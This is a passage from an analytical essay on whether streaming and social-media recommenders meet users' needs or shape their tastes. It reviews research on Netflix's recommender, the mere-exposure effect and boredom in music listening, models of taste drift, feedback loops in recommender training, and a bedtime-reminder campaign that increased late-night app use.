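In the table, the recommendation multiplies the audience by 1.8 in both rows. It adds more viewers in the second row because more people there were already inclined to watch. The Netflix model works in much the same way, since a title in a given position gets the same bonus for every user. The word "targeting" can therefore also mislead, because it suggests that Netflix has found the people who respond most strongly to a recommendation. Some people may be more suggestible than others, perhaps late at night or when they are lonely. The model cannot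 represent such differences, so the 41.9 per cent is weak evidence against the claim that recommenders exploit these people.

How much each factor matters also depends on the algorithm. When Zielnicki and colleagues simulated matrix factorisation, exposure mattered nearly as much as selection or targeting. The argument that recommenders satisfy needs therefore applies to good recommenders, and may not hold for a service with a cruder system or much less data.

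### Where the measured preferences come from

In the model, a user's taste is a summary of what she has watched, and earlier recommendations helped to produce that history. Selection is therefore not purely a measure of her own taste. If two years of suggestions had drawn someone into Korean drama, the model would represent her as liking Korean drama and attribute her watching the next one largely to selection.

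The model also can't measure how much users benefit, because the bonus includes every effect a recommendation has on a user's choice, whether it saves her a search, tells her something useful or tempts her. All of these raise viewing, but they don't benefit her equally.

The researchers also had an interest in the result. They disclose that five of them are Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company and that Aridor was a paid contractor. A 4 per cent advantage over a decade-old method is a modest claim, although Netflix's internal estimates suggest it is worth a lot of money.

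A narrower claim holds despite all three objections. Given the tastes people had in early 2025, whatever their origin, personal recommendations helped more people find something they were willing to watch than a list of hits would have. The randomised experiment supports the model behind this claim, and the MovieLens results fit it. There is also some evidence of benefit elsewhere. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on a different kind of recommender, reviews a large field experiment in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus (the difference between what a purchase is worth to them and what they pay) than a bestseller list did, though some consumers gained much more than others.

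### Eighty per cent of viewing

Netflix's best-known statistic comes from Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who wrote that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed". That figure looks odd if random recommendations would reduce engagement by only 16 per cent. The other 20 per cent of hours came from search, so the 80 per cent appears to cover everything that people did not search for. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also list the algorithm that orders the "Continue Watching" row among their recommendation algorithms, while Zielnicki and colleagues do not count that row as a recommendation. Counting hours also gives long series a lot of weight, since one decision can lead to 60 hours of viewing.

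In *Decoding the Defenders*, which promoted its Marvel series, Netflix later made the stronger claim that members discover more than 80 per cent of all shows through its recommendations. This is stronger than claiming that recommendations influence what members watch, because an algorithm can influence someone's choice of a show she discovered elsewhere.

In *The Internet Suggests*, the film scholar Mattias Frey reports surveys of 2,123 British and 1,300 American adults from November 2018. When he asked the British sample what was most likely to guide their choices on streaming services, 51 per cent named word of mouth. Only 13 per cent named personalised recommendations, and 7 per cent named prominence on the home screen. If they had to choose, 74 per cent would trust human critics to suggest something better, and 7 per cent would trust algorithms. Many of the people he interviewed rated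 the recommendations as very poor.

Frey developed the argument in his book *Netflix Recommends* (2021). He sees the algorithms as continuing older forms of advice, such as critics, television listings and the clerk at the video shop, and thinks both admirers and opponents of the algorithms exaggerate their power. Penning, reviewing the book, objects that his samples were too small. This criticism is weak because samples of this size normally have a margin of error of two or three percentage points, and the gap between word of mouth and personalised recommendations was 38 points. Her better objection is that studios may start making whatever the platforms' formulas favour, even if viewers ignore the recommendations.

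Platforms play a larger role in newer surveys. Among Americans who streamed for more than an hour a week in 2025, YouGov found that 58 per cent of men and 63 per cent of women learned about new shows from friends, family or colleagues, while 55 per cent of men and 58 per cent of women learned about them from a service's suggestions. Baby boomers named the services more often than they named people they knew. In Britain the gap was wider, with 68 per cent of women naming people they knew and 51 per cent naming the services. YouGov asked only regular streamers, and it asked how they find out about shows, whereas Frey asked what guides their choices. The figures therefore don't show that recommendations have quadrupled in importance since Frey's survey.

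Netflix and Frey can both be right because they measure different moments in a viewer's choice. A viewer might hear about a drama from a colleague, then see it on Netflix a few days later and press play. Netflix can count this as a recommended play, and the viewer can truthfully tell a pollster that her colleague recommended it. Such cases are probably common. EMARKETER's *Streamers lose content discovery influence as social media shapes viewing choices* reports an industry survey in which 68 per cent of viewers did at least some of their deciding outside television apps before they started streaming.

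Recommendations can also start word of mouth, since the colleague may have found the drama through one. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that a mid-sized title occasionally reaches enough of the right people that they start talking about it online and interest snowballs. Viewers may also underestimate how much the homepage matters, because they can compare the 20 titles they see but don't consider the thousands they never see. So neither the 80 per cent nor the 13 per cent measures how much viewing the recommender causes. The simulated loss of 16 per cent, measured against random suggestions, comes closer.

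### When a satisfied want leaves a need unmet

Even when a recommendation gives a viewer exactly what she wanted, she may have needed something else, such as sleep. If every extra hour of viewing met a need, people should feel better in weeks when they watch more. To look for such effects, Johannes, Dienlin and colleagues (2022), in *No effect of different types of media on well-being*, surveyed a representative British sample of 2,159 people weekly for six weeks during the first lockdown of 2020. They asked about music, television, films, games, books, magazines and audiobooks.

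When people went from watching no television to watching some, their mood at the end of the week was about a third of a point higher on an eleven-point scale. An extra hour beyond their usual amount lowered mood by an estimated hundredth of a point, too little to distinguish from zero. Watching some television may therefore meet a need that watching more does not, but a platform that adds up hours gives the first and the twentieth the same value. Weekly mood is only a rough measure of the value of culture, though, because a film can be well worth seeing without changing how happy or anxious someone feels at the end of the week.

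*Music Listening Predicted Improved Life Satisfaction in University Students*, a study from early in the pandemic, found that students were more satisfied with their lives when they listened to more music than usual, and less satisfied when they watched more television, films and streaming video. It is unclear which came first, since people may watch more because they are having a bad week.

Regret is more informative about particular choices. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) combined 34,000 smartphone screenshots with participants' ratings of how much they regretted each session. Participants most regretted looking at recommended content and comment threads, followed by content from accounts they subscribed to, and regretted messaging and searching less. Earlier research summarised in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) may explain this, as it found that most of the sessions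 people regretted began with a real purpose and slid into mindless use. This evidence comes from social media, where a feed offers a new temptation every few seconds, so it may not apply to choosing a two-hour film. *Before You Scroll Again* also notes that people regret what they did more in the short run, while regret over what they failed to do builds up over the years. A survey straight after a session would therefore miss someone's regret at never having watched the films she meant to see.

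The most direct test is *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained one algorithm to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants one recommendation, either from one of these algorithms or at random. Where the two algorithms disagreed, 52 per cent of participants offered the "actual" pick chose to read it, compared with 40 per cent of those offered the "ideal" pick. Everyone then read the recommended article, regardless of their choice. People enjoyed the "actual" picks more, by 4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale, but the "ideal" picks left them feeling better off, by 3.91 to 3.20. They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for a service that made "ideal"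 picks.

Both algorithms beat random recommendations on every measure, including how much better off people said they felt. Recommendations based on what people actually wanted therefore seemed to help them, though they reported a larger benefit from recommendations based on their ideals. The "ideal" algorithm was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the "actual" one a paternity scandal. People may say the finance tips left them better off partly because they think they should, which could explain some of the difference.

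## How repeated exposure changes what people like

Earlier recommendations may have helped produce the tastes that a recommender now serves. For example, if a service suggests ambient music to a listener for three years, the music becomes familiar, and familiarity alone can make people like something more.

### Familiarity and boredom

People tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Robert Zajonc first described it in 1968, according to *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening*, a review of brain-imaging research. Many experiments on the effect have used meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't read Japanese. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) highlight one that is closer to what a recommender does. Participants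 repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each extra viewing raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. The effect may therefore be stronger when people hardly notice the exposure, as could be the case with background music.

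But people also get bored. Another psychologist, Daniel Berlyne, explained this with two opposing effects of repetition. It makes things more pleasant by making them familiar, but it also makes them tedious. Familiarity has the larger effect at first and tedium later, so liking rises and then falls in an upside-down U.

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for this curve in the logs of a major streaming service. They took seven albums released on the same day in November 2021 and followed 125,000 users through their first 40 encounters with a song. If a user played at least 30 seconds, they counted it as a listen. The curve they fitted to the results is

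Pr(listen) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048*x* − 0.0002*x*²)

where *x* is the number of times the song has come up, and Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the score in brackets into a probability. The second time a song comes up, the probability of a listen is 78.9 per cent. It peaks at 79.5 per cent the twelfth time, then falls to 78.5 per cent by the twenty-fifth and 74.8 per cent by the fortieth. The rise is tiny, at about six extra listens per thousand plays, and the fall is several times larger. (The equation is only an approximation, because the real curve wasn't symmetrical.)

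These figures are limited evidence about liking because the sample includes only people who came across the same song 40 times in two months. Most were therefore fans, and anyone who gave up after five plays is missing. Someone may also let a song run just because the album is on. But for 30 classic rock albums, including Nirvana's "Nevermind", the same researchers found no initial rise, only a slow decline. Berlyne's theory predicts this if most listeners had got to know the songs years before.

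Other evidence on music is mixed. Sguerra and colleagues cite a review in which 50 of 57 studies were compatible with the upside-down U. The test was lenient, because a study in which liking only rose or only fell could count as showing one side of the curve. They also cite an analysis of 268 curves from experiments with many kinds of material, which found an upside-down U overall but the opposite shape for sounds.

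In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) found that average liking was still rising after 28 hearings, for simple and complex music alike. They asked 15 adults to play 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts once a day, at home or in the car, for about four weeks. Only four listeners showed any sign of a decline, and it was weak. Madison and Schiölde suspect that earlier studies found boredom partly because participants heard the same clip several times in one sitting. Their own participants were unusually keen on music, though, and every excerpt got the same number of plays, so there was no unplayed music for comparison.

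Repetition doesn't increase liking for all music equally. The strongest predictor of liking in Madison and Schiölde's experiment was whether a person already listened to similar music. *The Behavioural Economics of Music*, a review, describes one study in which repetition made people like emotionally positive music more and negative music less. In another, it increased liking for familiar pop but not for a little-known classical piece. A recommender that repeatedly plays someone a style she finds unpleasant may therefore only strengthen her dislike.

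These results mostly concern particular pieces of music. Someone who tires of a song after 40 plays still likes the genre and may want more songs like it. People seldom watch a film or read a book dozens of times, so for these, exposure to a genre or author may matter more than exposure to a single work. *Ex2Vec* (2023), a recommender model based on the mere exposure effect, is limited to music partly for this reason.

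### Learning how to listen

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy offered another explanation in their 1988 theory of addiction. Past consumption builds up a stock, which economists call consumption capital, that affects how much a person gets from consuming more. The idea applies to harmless habits as well as harmful ones. Someone who has heard a lot of jazz can follow an improvisation that would bore a beginner, so she gets more out of the next record.

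A simple version of the theory is

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*S*ₜ + *c*ₜ

where *S* is the stock, *c* is new listening and δ is the share of the stock that fades each week. If a listener plays ten hours of jazz a week and a fifth of the stock fades, it levels off at 50. If she then stops, it falls to about 20 after four weeks.

This doesn't fit neatly into either preference discovery or preference shift. She would choose differently now, but her enjoyment still depends on skill and listening in the same way. Nor was she wrong about jazz at first, since she did enjoy it less then. Becker and Murphy assume that people foresee how their consumption today will affect their enjoyment later and choose accordingly. That is plausible for someone who signs up for a jazz appreciation course, but less so for someone who leaves a playlist running and lets the service decide which skills she acquires.

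### When the listener's own vector moves

Matrix factorisation adjusts the recommender's estimate of a listener each time she plays something. Curmei and colleagues write equations for how the listener herself might change. For mere exposure, their rule is

new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly her taste moves. Take the listener whose vector was (0.8, 0.2), with dance first and ambient second, and let γ be 0.1. An ambient track with the vector (0, 1) moves her to (0.72, 0.28). After five such tracks she is at (0.47, 0.53) and prefers ambient. She doesn't have to enjoy any of them, since under this rule her taste moves towards whatever she hears.

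Their second rule draws on operant conditioning, the tendency to repeat what has brought a reward. The listener's taste moves towards a track that is better than she expected and away from one that is worse. The third describes hedonic adaptation, in which people's enjoyment drifts back to a usual level. Suppose that level is her original (0.8, 0.2) and her taste also moves a tenth of the remaining distance each round. Five rounds after the ambient music stops, her ambient score will have fallen from 0.53 to 0.39.

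If a service plays the same track repeatedly, the result depends on which rule governs how the listener's taste changes. With mere exposure alone, her taste ends up matching the track. With conditioning, she swings between enthusiasm and boredom, because each good experience raises the standard for the next. With adaptation alone, she returns to her old taste whatever the service plays.

Curmei and colleagues only simulated these listeners. They don't claim that the equations fit real users, and they know of no psychological evidence for the swings. They also treat seeing an item and playing it as the same thing. Still, their work is a useful warning that the psychological rule a researcher chooses for a simulation can largely determine how powerful the recommender looks. Curmei and colleagues make a similar criticism of the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, in which users adopt preferences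 that are easier to satisfy. People may behave like that, but Carroll and colleagues don't discuss whether recommender users do.

### Discovering a taste that never changes

In the fixed-taste model of Della Lena and colleagues, the consumer revises her estimate of what she likes by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + weight × surprise

A listener's surprise is the pleasure she felt minus the pleasure she expected. How much it changes her opinion of each genre depends on a weight, which is set by how unsure she still is about that genre and what she has heard it with. The weight can be negative, so a pleasant surprise from one genre can lower her opinion of another.

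Suppose a service always mixes jazz and ambient music in equal parts. In each mix, the jazz gives a listener 8 points of pleasure and the ambient music gives her 2, but she believes each gives her 5. She expects 10 points and, apart from the effects of her mood, gets 10. Because nothing surprises her, she could play a thousand of these mixes without learning that she much prefers jazz. If she had been wrong about the total, she would have corrected it, but she still wouldn't have known how much of the pleasure came from each genre.

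One evening she hears the same amount of jazz by itself. She expects 5 points and gets 8, a surprise of 3. If she began equally unsure about both genres, her uncertainty about each was as large as the random effect of her mood, and she has heard a great many mixes, then the surprise has a weight of one-third for jazz and minus one-third for ambient. Her estimate for jazz rises to 6. Her estimate for ambient falls to 4, although she didn't play any, because she knows that the two add up to 10. After ten evenings of jazz alone, her estimates average 7.5 and 2.5. What she likes hasn't changed, but her listening history may now look like that of someone whose taste has shifted from ambient to jazz.

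Della Lena and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied the model to box-office earnings, treating each film as a bundle of actors. They had to remove overlapping actors, such as Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint of the Harry Potter films, because two actors who appear in exactly the same films are statistically indistinguishable.

Della Lena and colleagues prove that a service that knows nothing about what its users like can slow their learning most by repeatedly offering each person the combinations they have already encountered most often. They liken this to popularity bias. Over the long run, people learn fastest when they try each thing separately and equally often.

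The model assumes that the listener notices only her total pleasure. This assumption is weak for playlists, because songs play one after another and most people can tell which ones they are enjoying. The model is more convincing when people experience the parts together, as with an actor in a film or a singer over a particular beat.

To distinguish discovery from shift, researchers could give two similar groups different music for a year, then let both try everything for long enough to learn what they like. The groups should end up with similar tastes if the first year only taught people about the tastes they already had, but some difference should remain if it changed those tastes.

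### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Both explanations assume that people have a preference before anyone asks about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked, so their answer depends on how the question is put. For example, many people prefer a bet with a high chance of a small prize to one with a low chance of a large prize, but when asked to price each bet, they often put a higher price on the second.

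If people form their opinion of a film as they rate it, a predicted rating on the screen may influence that opinion. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this with television programmes and jokes in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). They showed people predicted ratings that were deliberately too high or too low. People's own ratings moved towards the predictions, and larger distortions had larger effects. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

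It is unclear whether people's tastes changed or only the ratings they reported. The influence of reliability suggests that people treated the prediction as information, rather than simply picking a number close to the last one they had seen. A viewer who expects a good comedy may laugh more and enjoy it more. Or she may enjoy it as much as she would have anyway, but give it an extra star because she doubts her own judgement. A rating taken straight afterwards can't distinguish between the two.

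Even if she did enjoy that one comedy more, this would not show that her taste had changed. To test that, researchers would have to remove the predictions and see what she chose weeks later. The result is more worrying for the company than for the viewer, because the company will overestimate how accurate its predictions are if it treats these ratings as independent evidence of taste.

### Four weeks of electronic music

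*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) followed people for 12 weeks, long enough to see whether a change lasted. The researchers recruited 110 Spotify users aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks, they only collected information about participants' attitudes and listening. For the next four, participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday, 20 in all, each made of excerpts from four tracks. The sessions then stopped, and participants answered a final questionnaire four weeks later.

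Half the participants, the high-diversity group, heard a different kind of electronic music in each session, including ambient. The low-diversity group heard only trance, an energetic dance style. The researchers measured openness by how often a participant would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music, from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). A timed sorting task measured implicit attitudes, meaning how readily people associated the names of electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words.

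The researchers analysed data from the 94 people who took part regularly. Median openness was 4 at the start, after the sessions and at the end. A more sensitive comparison found a small rise after the sessions. The later score was higher in 54 per cent of pairs, where 50 per cent would mean no change (*p* = 0.05). Four weeks later the figure was 52 per cent, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). Implicit attitudes became slightly less favourable. On a scale where zero is neutral, the median fell from about 0.07 to 0.01 after the sessions and was 0.02 at the end.

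Diversity made no measurable difference to either attitude. At the end, the high-diversity group scored 0.09 points lower on openness, with a standard error of 0.26, so the true difference could be in either direction. These results don't support the claim in Porcaro and colleagues' abstract that diversity plays a role in increasing openness.

Diversity did affect curiosity. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks for no extra pay. In the median session, 15 people in the high-diversity group did so, compared with 9 in the low-diversity group. The high-diversity group seems to have liked its sessions somewhat less, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.10). A recommender that selected sessions by immediate liking would probably have chosen trance every day, even though variety produced more curiosity.

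Participants also learned about the genre. At the end of the study, they rated how much they agreed that electronic music is varied and how much they would have agreed before the study. Average agreement rose from 3.02 to 4.21 out of 5 in the high-diversity group and from 3.19 to 3.85 in the other. The comparison is less reliable because participants were recalling their earlier views, but hearing 20 kinds of electronic music could well have this effect. Learning that a genre is more varied than they thought doesn't necessarily make people like it more.

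The study had no group without recommendations, so the small rise in openness could have come from the music, from answering the same questions repeatedly, or from wanting to please the researchers. Participants were also fairly open to begin with, so many had little room to become more so. The 20 sessions added up to just one hour of electronic music, about as much music as participants listened to in a day. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether recommendations change tastes, either over 20 sessions or over years.

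Some listeners say recommendations changed what they like. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) interviewed 14 people for *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience*. One had never liked electronic dance music, but after algorithms suggested various tracks, this listener began to notice differences within the genre and eventually played it more often. This sounds a lot like consumption capital. Another interviewee considered some genres "definitely awful" and didn't want to hear them, but also thought that having no choice was the only way to hear something radically new.

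Liang and Willemsen tested gentler methods in two studies published in 2022. They used nudges, which are design choices that steer people without removing any options, and found that listing distant genres first encourages listeners to explore them. In the longer study, people chose a genre and explored it with a purpose-built tool in four sessions over six weeks. The researchers varied how closely the initial playlist matched each person's existing taste. This affected how far people ventured in the second session, but the effect faded afterward. Over the six weeks, participants' top tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to their chosen genre.

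This evidence comes from people's ordinary listening, which makes it better than a questionnaire in one respect. But the listeners had picked the genre themselves, so they may have been about to explore it anyway. The initial playlist's influence also faded, which suggests that a nudge can affect what people listen to at first without determining what they listen to later.

### When people look for what the feed leaves out

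Some tastes persist when exposure changes. The largest test comes from outside culture and concerns hateful posts, meaning those that attacked or threatened minorities, mainly India's Muslims. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which replaced the personalised feeds of two million randomly selected users with randomly chosen posts. Another six million users kept their usual feeds.

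Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer of these posts and shared 20 per cent fewer. When they saw one, they were 18 per cent more likely to share it. Kalra concludes that people sought out the posts they wanted when the algorithm stopped supplying them. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

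Users also spent 35 per cent less time on the platform. Those who had previously seen the most hateful posts cut the number of posts they viewed especially sharply, and reported spending more time on other apps. Many seem to have pursued their interest in such posts elsewhere, which suggests that recommendations alone had not sustained it.

Kalra estimates that a 1 per cent cut in exposure to hateful posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16 per cent. That figure comes from a model that assumes fixed preferences, so it isn't independent proof that preferences are fixed. Prejudice is also probably harder to change than a liking for ambient music, because family, religion and politics help to sustain it.

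The experiment is also better at showing whether an existing taste survives than whether exposure can create a new one. Users who had previously seen the fewest hateful posts saw more of them under the random feed but did not share more. However, the increase was only from about 10 posts a month to 13, which is very little exposure compared with three years of daily suggestions.

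## How the system learns from behaviour it caused

A recommender shows a user some items, and the service logs her responses. The service then retrains the recommender on the log, and the retrained recommender picks what she sees next. This cycle is a feedback loop because earlier recommendations help produce the data used to choose later ones. The loop can distort the recommender's estimates of people's tastes even if those tastes never change. If they do change, the loop can also push them further in whatever direction the recommendations happened to take.

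### What the log leaves out

Suppose a user would play half the jazz tracks and half the folk tracks she was shown. If the system shows her 100 jazz tracks and no folk, its log will contain 50 jazz plays and no folk plays.

A system that counts plays infers that she likes jazz and has no interest in folk, so it keeps showing her jazz. After another 100 showings the count is about 100 to 0, and the mistake looks better supported than before. The mistake could have started by chance. If the system picked a genre at random until she played a track, and then always showed the genre with more plays, it would keep showing her the genre of that first track.

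A system that divides plays by showings gets the right rate for jazz, 50/100, but for folk it gets 0/0, which is undefined. The log would look the same whether she would accept folk 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, so no calculation on it can recover her taste for folk. But the gap is now visible, and engineers can choose how to fill it. If they enter a zero, they repeat the original mistake. If they start every genre with one imaginary play and one imaginary refusal, jazz scores 51/102 and folk scores 1/2, a tie that justifies showing her some folk.

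Dividing plays by showings corrects for unequal exposure, but not for any effect that exposure has on the listener. If repetition had steadily raised her acceptance of jazz from 40 to 60 per cent over the 100 showings, the log would still hold about 50 plays and the system would still estimate her taste at 0.5.

### Similar behaviour without similar tastes

The same loop can make people with different tastes look alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a small example with two film viewers. A recommender that acts on its early data first infers that both like dramas, and later wrongly infers that they have the same tastes. A recommender that picks films at random avoids this mistake.

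*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the problem with 100 users. It compared several kinds of recommender, including matrix factorisation and a popularity list, with an ideal one that knew what each user would enjoy. One version of the simulation trained each recommender once, halfway through 100 rounds, while the other retrained it every round after the first ten.

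The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people have each chosen 50 items and have 20 in common, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

After a single round of training, a small excess appeared and then went away. With constant retraining, the excess kept growing for every recommender except a random one, and users got no extra enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their choices least generally overlapped most with the user the system considered most similar to them.

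Chaney and colleagues kept every user's tastes fixed throughout this simulation, so people's listening histories can converge without their tastes converging. This weakens one argument for the manipulation account, but it doesn't support the need-satisfaction account either, since these users missed things they would have liked more.

The result depends on how users choose. Each simulated user picks exactly one item per round, never picks the same item twice, and strongly favours items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplies an item's appeal by *n*^−0.8, where *n* is its position, so the tenth item must be more than six times as appealing as the first to be chosen over it. Chaney and colleagues report similar results with other position rules. But real listeners also replay favourites and search for things, which gives a service information that the simulated users never supplied.

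One remedy is to give a play more weight if the system was unlikely to show the item. Suppose the service had shown jazz 90 times and folk 10 times, and people had played jazz 45 times and folk 5 times. Dividing each genre's plays by its share of showings gives 45/0.9 = 50 for jazz and 5/0.1 = 50 for folk, so the two genres get equal weight. In a preliminary test, weighting of this general kind made the simulated users less alike and better off. The method requires the service to record what it showed as well as what people played, and it can't help with a genre that had no chance of being shown.

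### When the tastes move too

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the user's interests change. In their simulation, the user's interest in an item is a number *μ*, and the chance that she clicks on it when she sees it is 1/(1 + *e*^−*μ*). If clicks reinforce her interest in an item, *μ* rises by a small fixed amount each time she clicks on it and falls by the same amount each time she sees it and doesn't click.

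At *μ* = 0 she clicks half the time, so on average her interest does not change. At *μ* = 1 she clicks 73 per cent of the time and her interest tends to rise. At *μ* = 3 she clicks 95 per cent of the time and her interest tends to rise faster. A mild dislike grows in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if there is no limit to how far it moves from where it began. The degeneracy is weak if the interest may still come back at times, and strong if it eventually stays beyond any limit one might set. They prove that interest in an item the system never stops showing becomes weakly degenerate under mild conditions, which are roughly that interest above some level always has a chance of rising and interest below it a chance of falling. For strong degeneracy, they also require that each step has a maximum size and that extreme interests, on average, keep becoming more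 extreme by at least some fixed amount.

In a simulation with 100 items, a recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and always recommended her five favourite items made her interests degenerate faster than two recommenders that had to learn from her clicks. Random recommendations were the slowest, so greater accuracy sped up the degeneration. Adding a small random error to the perfect recommender also sped it up, because the recommender then sometimes showed items whose appeal could grow faster than that of her original favourites. Larger errors slowed it down.

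In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies her interest in an item by 1 + *k*. If her interest starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1, it reaches 6.7 after 20 showings. If *k* is −0.1, it falls to 0.12, and further showings bring it closer to zero. The runaway result therefore depends on the assumption that repeated showings strengthen people's interest rather than bore them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody usually knows which rule real users follow.

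Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study users whose tastes drift towards whatever they see. Their recommender is a bandit algorithm, which divides its choices between trying uncertain options and repeating what has worked. It wrongly assumes that tastes are fixed, yet under some conditions it still learns what people like. But if it mostly repeats what has worked, it can drive users' preferences towards opposite extremes. They also review an earlier model by Kalimeris and colleagues with a similar drift, in which engagement rises while preferences become less diverse.

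All these models assume the drift, so they show what would follow from it but aren't evidence that it happens. In Porcaro and colleagues' experiment, an hour of electronic music spread over four weeks produced hardly any drift.

### Accurate predictions of boredom

In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the marketing researcher Samsun Knight explains his 2026 model, in which boredom is central. He combines consumption capital with the upside-down U, so a listener needs some exposure to a style before she enjoys it, but too much makes it stale. Platforms see only her engagement, so they can't separate the quality of the music from her familiarity with it.

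In a made-up example of how this can go wrong, disco gives a listener 8 points of enjoyment a week when it is fresh, but 5 when her service plays it constantly. Hip-hop gives her 3 points in the first week and half a point more each week as she learns to listen to it, up to 8. The service tests hip-hop for two weeks, gets an average of 3.25, and goes back to disco. Her total enjoyment of hip-hop would have taken nine weeks to catch up with constant disco. After that, the service could have alternated the two styles and kept both near 8.

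Knight calls this problem myopia. It affects even a platform that understands how familiarity works, because a taste for a new genre can take years to form, far longer than companies' tests usually last.

A platform can also wrongly treat the 5 for disco and the 3 for hip-hop as fixed facts about the music. It predicts 5 for disco and gets 5, because it keeps overplaying disco. Whenever it briefly tries hip-hop again, it gets about 3, because it never plays enough for her to learn. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. Every prediction is accurate as long as the platform keeps behaving the same way, and there is no sign in its data that she could be getting 8. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that in the model such a platform eventually stops trying new things.

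Some prediction error can get the platform out of this trap. Suppose its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point, and add a third style that will never give the listener more than 1 point. The platform then rates hip-hop above disco about 8 per cent of the time, but rates the third style above disco only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Most of its mistakes therefore give her useful practice with hip-hop and a rest from disco. If the errors are enormous, the platform picks all three styles about equally often, and she spends a third of her time on music she will never enjoy. In Knight's model, too, welfare rises with error at first and then falls.

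Jiang and colleagues found that a small error made things worse. The two models give different results because they are built on different assumptions about repetition. If people never tire of their favourites, an error helps the system find something even more absorbing, but if they do tire, it gives them some relief from repetition. The evidence on boredom is mixed even for single songs, and Knight's conclusion depends on people tiring of whole styles over many years.

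Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in 1973 and took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. He imagines an algorithm that controlled all music discovery in 1978, tested hip-hop on disco and funk fans, and dropped it. But radio stations mostly avoided hip-hop for years, and it grew anyway. To stop it, an algorithm would have had to replace the parties as well as the radio, so the danger depends on how much of people's discovery happens on platforms.

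Knight has tested the model in 1,000 simulated trials but not on listeners. Dolan suggests comparing how quickly people tire of a genre on services with precise personalisation and on services that rely more on human or random selection. Researchers could also use old streaming records to check whether people tired of genres faster after precise recommendations arrived. The first test would be hard to interpret because people choose their services, and the second because a lot else about music changed over the same years. A company could settle the question by randomly varying how precise its recommendations are and following users for several years, but few are likely to run an experiment for that long.

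### The campaign that kept people awake

The best evidence of this loop on a real platform comes from a celebrity campaign that Luo, Yao and Zhang analyse in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The campaign's stated purpose was to get people to go to bed, and 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late. For about a week from 29 April 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so it added at most one video to the about 400 they were shown each day.

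The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Total use remained about 1 per cent higher for the next six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

Only 18 per cent of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference in late-night use between the two groups, they raised it by 93 per cent among people who saw one because of the campaign. This is a surprisingly large effect for a single clip, and Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender amplified it.

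Their explanation resembles the example of jazz and folk. The recommender had seldom shown some users anything about celebrities, so it had little evidence of whether they would like it. The researchers also assume that a recommender changes what it recommends only when new evidence passes some threshold, and they call the range below it the "inaction zone". The campaign made the system show something it would otherwise have left out, and the responses were strong enough to change its later recommendations.

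Treated users' recommendations stayed different after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in their recommendations was 3.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, than in other users'. The share of anime was 2.5 per cent higher, while the shares of music and books were 1.0 and 2.4 per cent lower. In general, a category gained more if it had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the campaign.

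Luo, Yao and Zhang think it unlikely that the reminders worked entirely as advertisements for celebrities, though they can't rule it out. If they had, users should have become especially willing to play celebrity-related videos when the system offered them. Users became more willing to play almost everything, but the increase was not reliably larger for categories close to celebrity entertainment. With only 38 categories, the test could have missed a weak pattern. Viewing of live streams, which this recommender doesn't select, did not change, which is evidence against the clips having made people fonder of the app in general.

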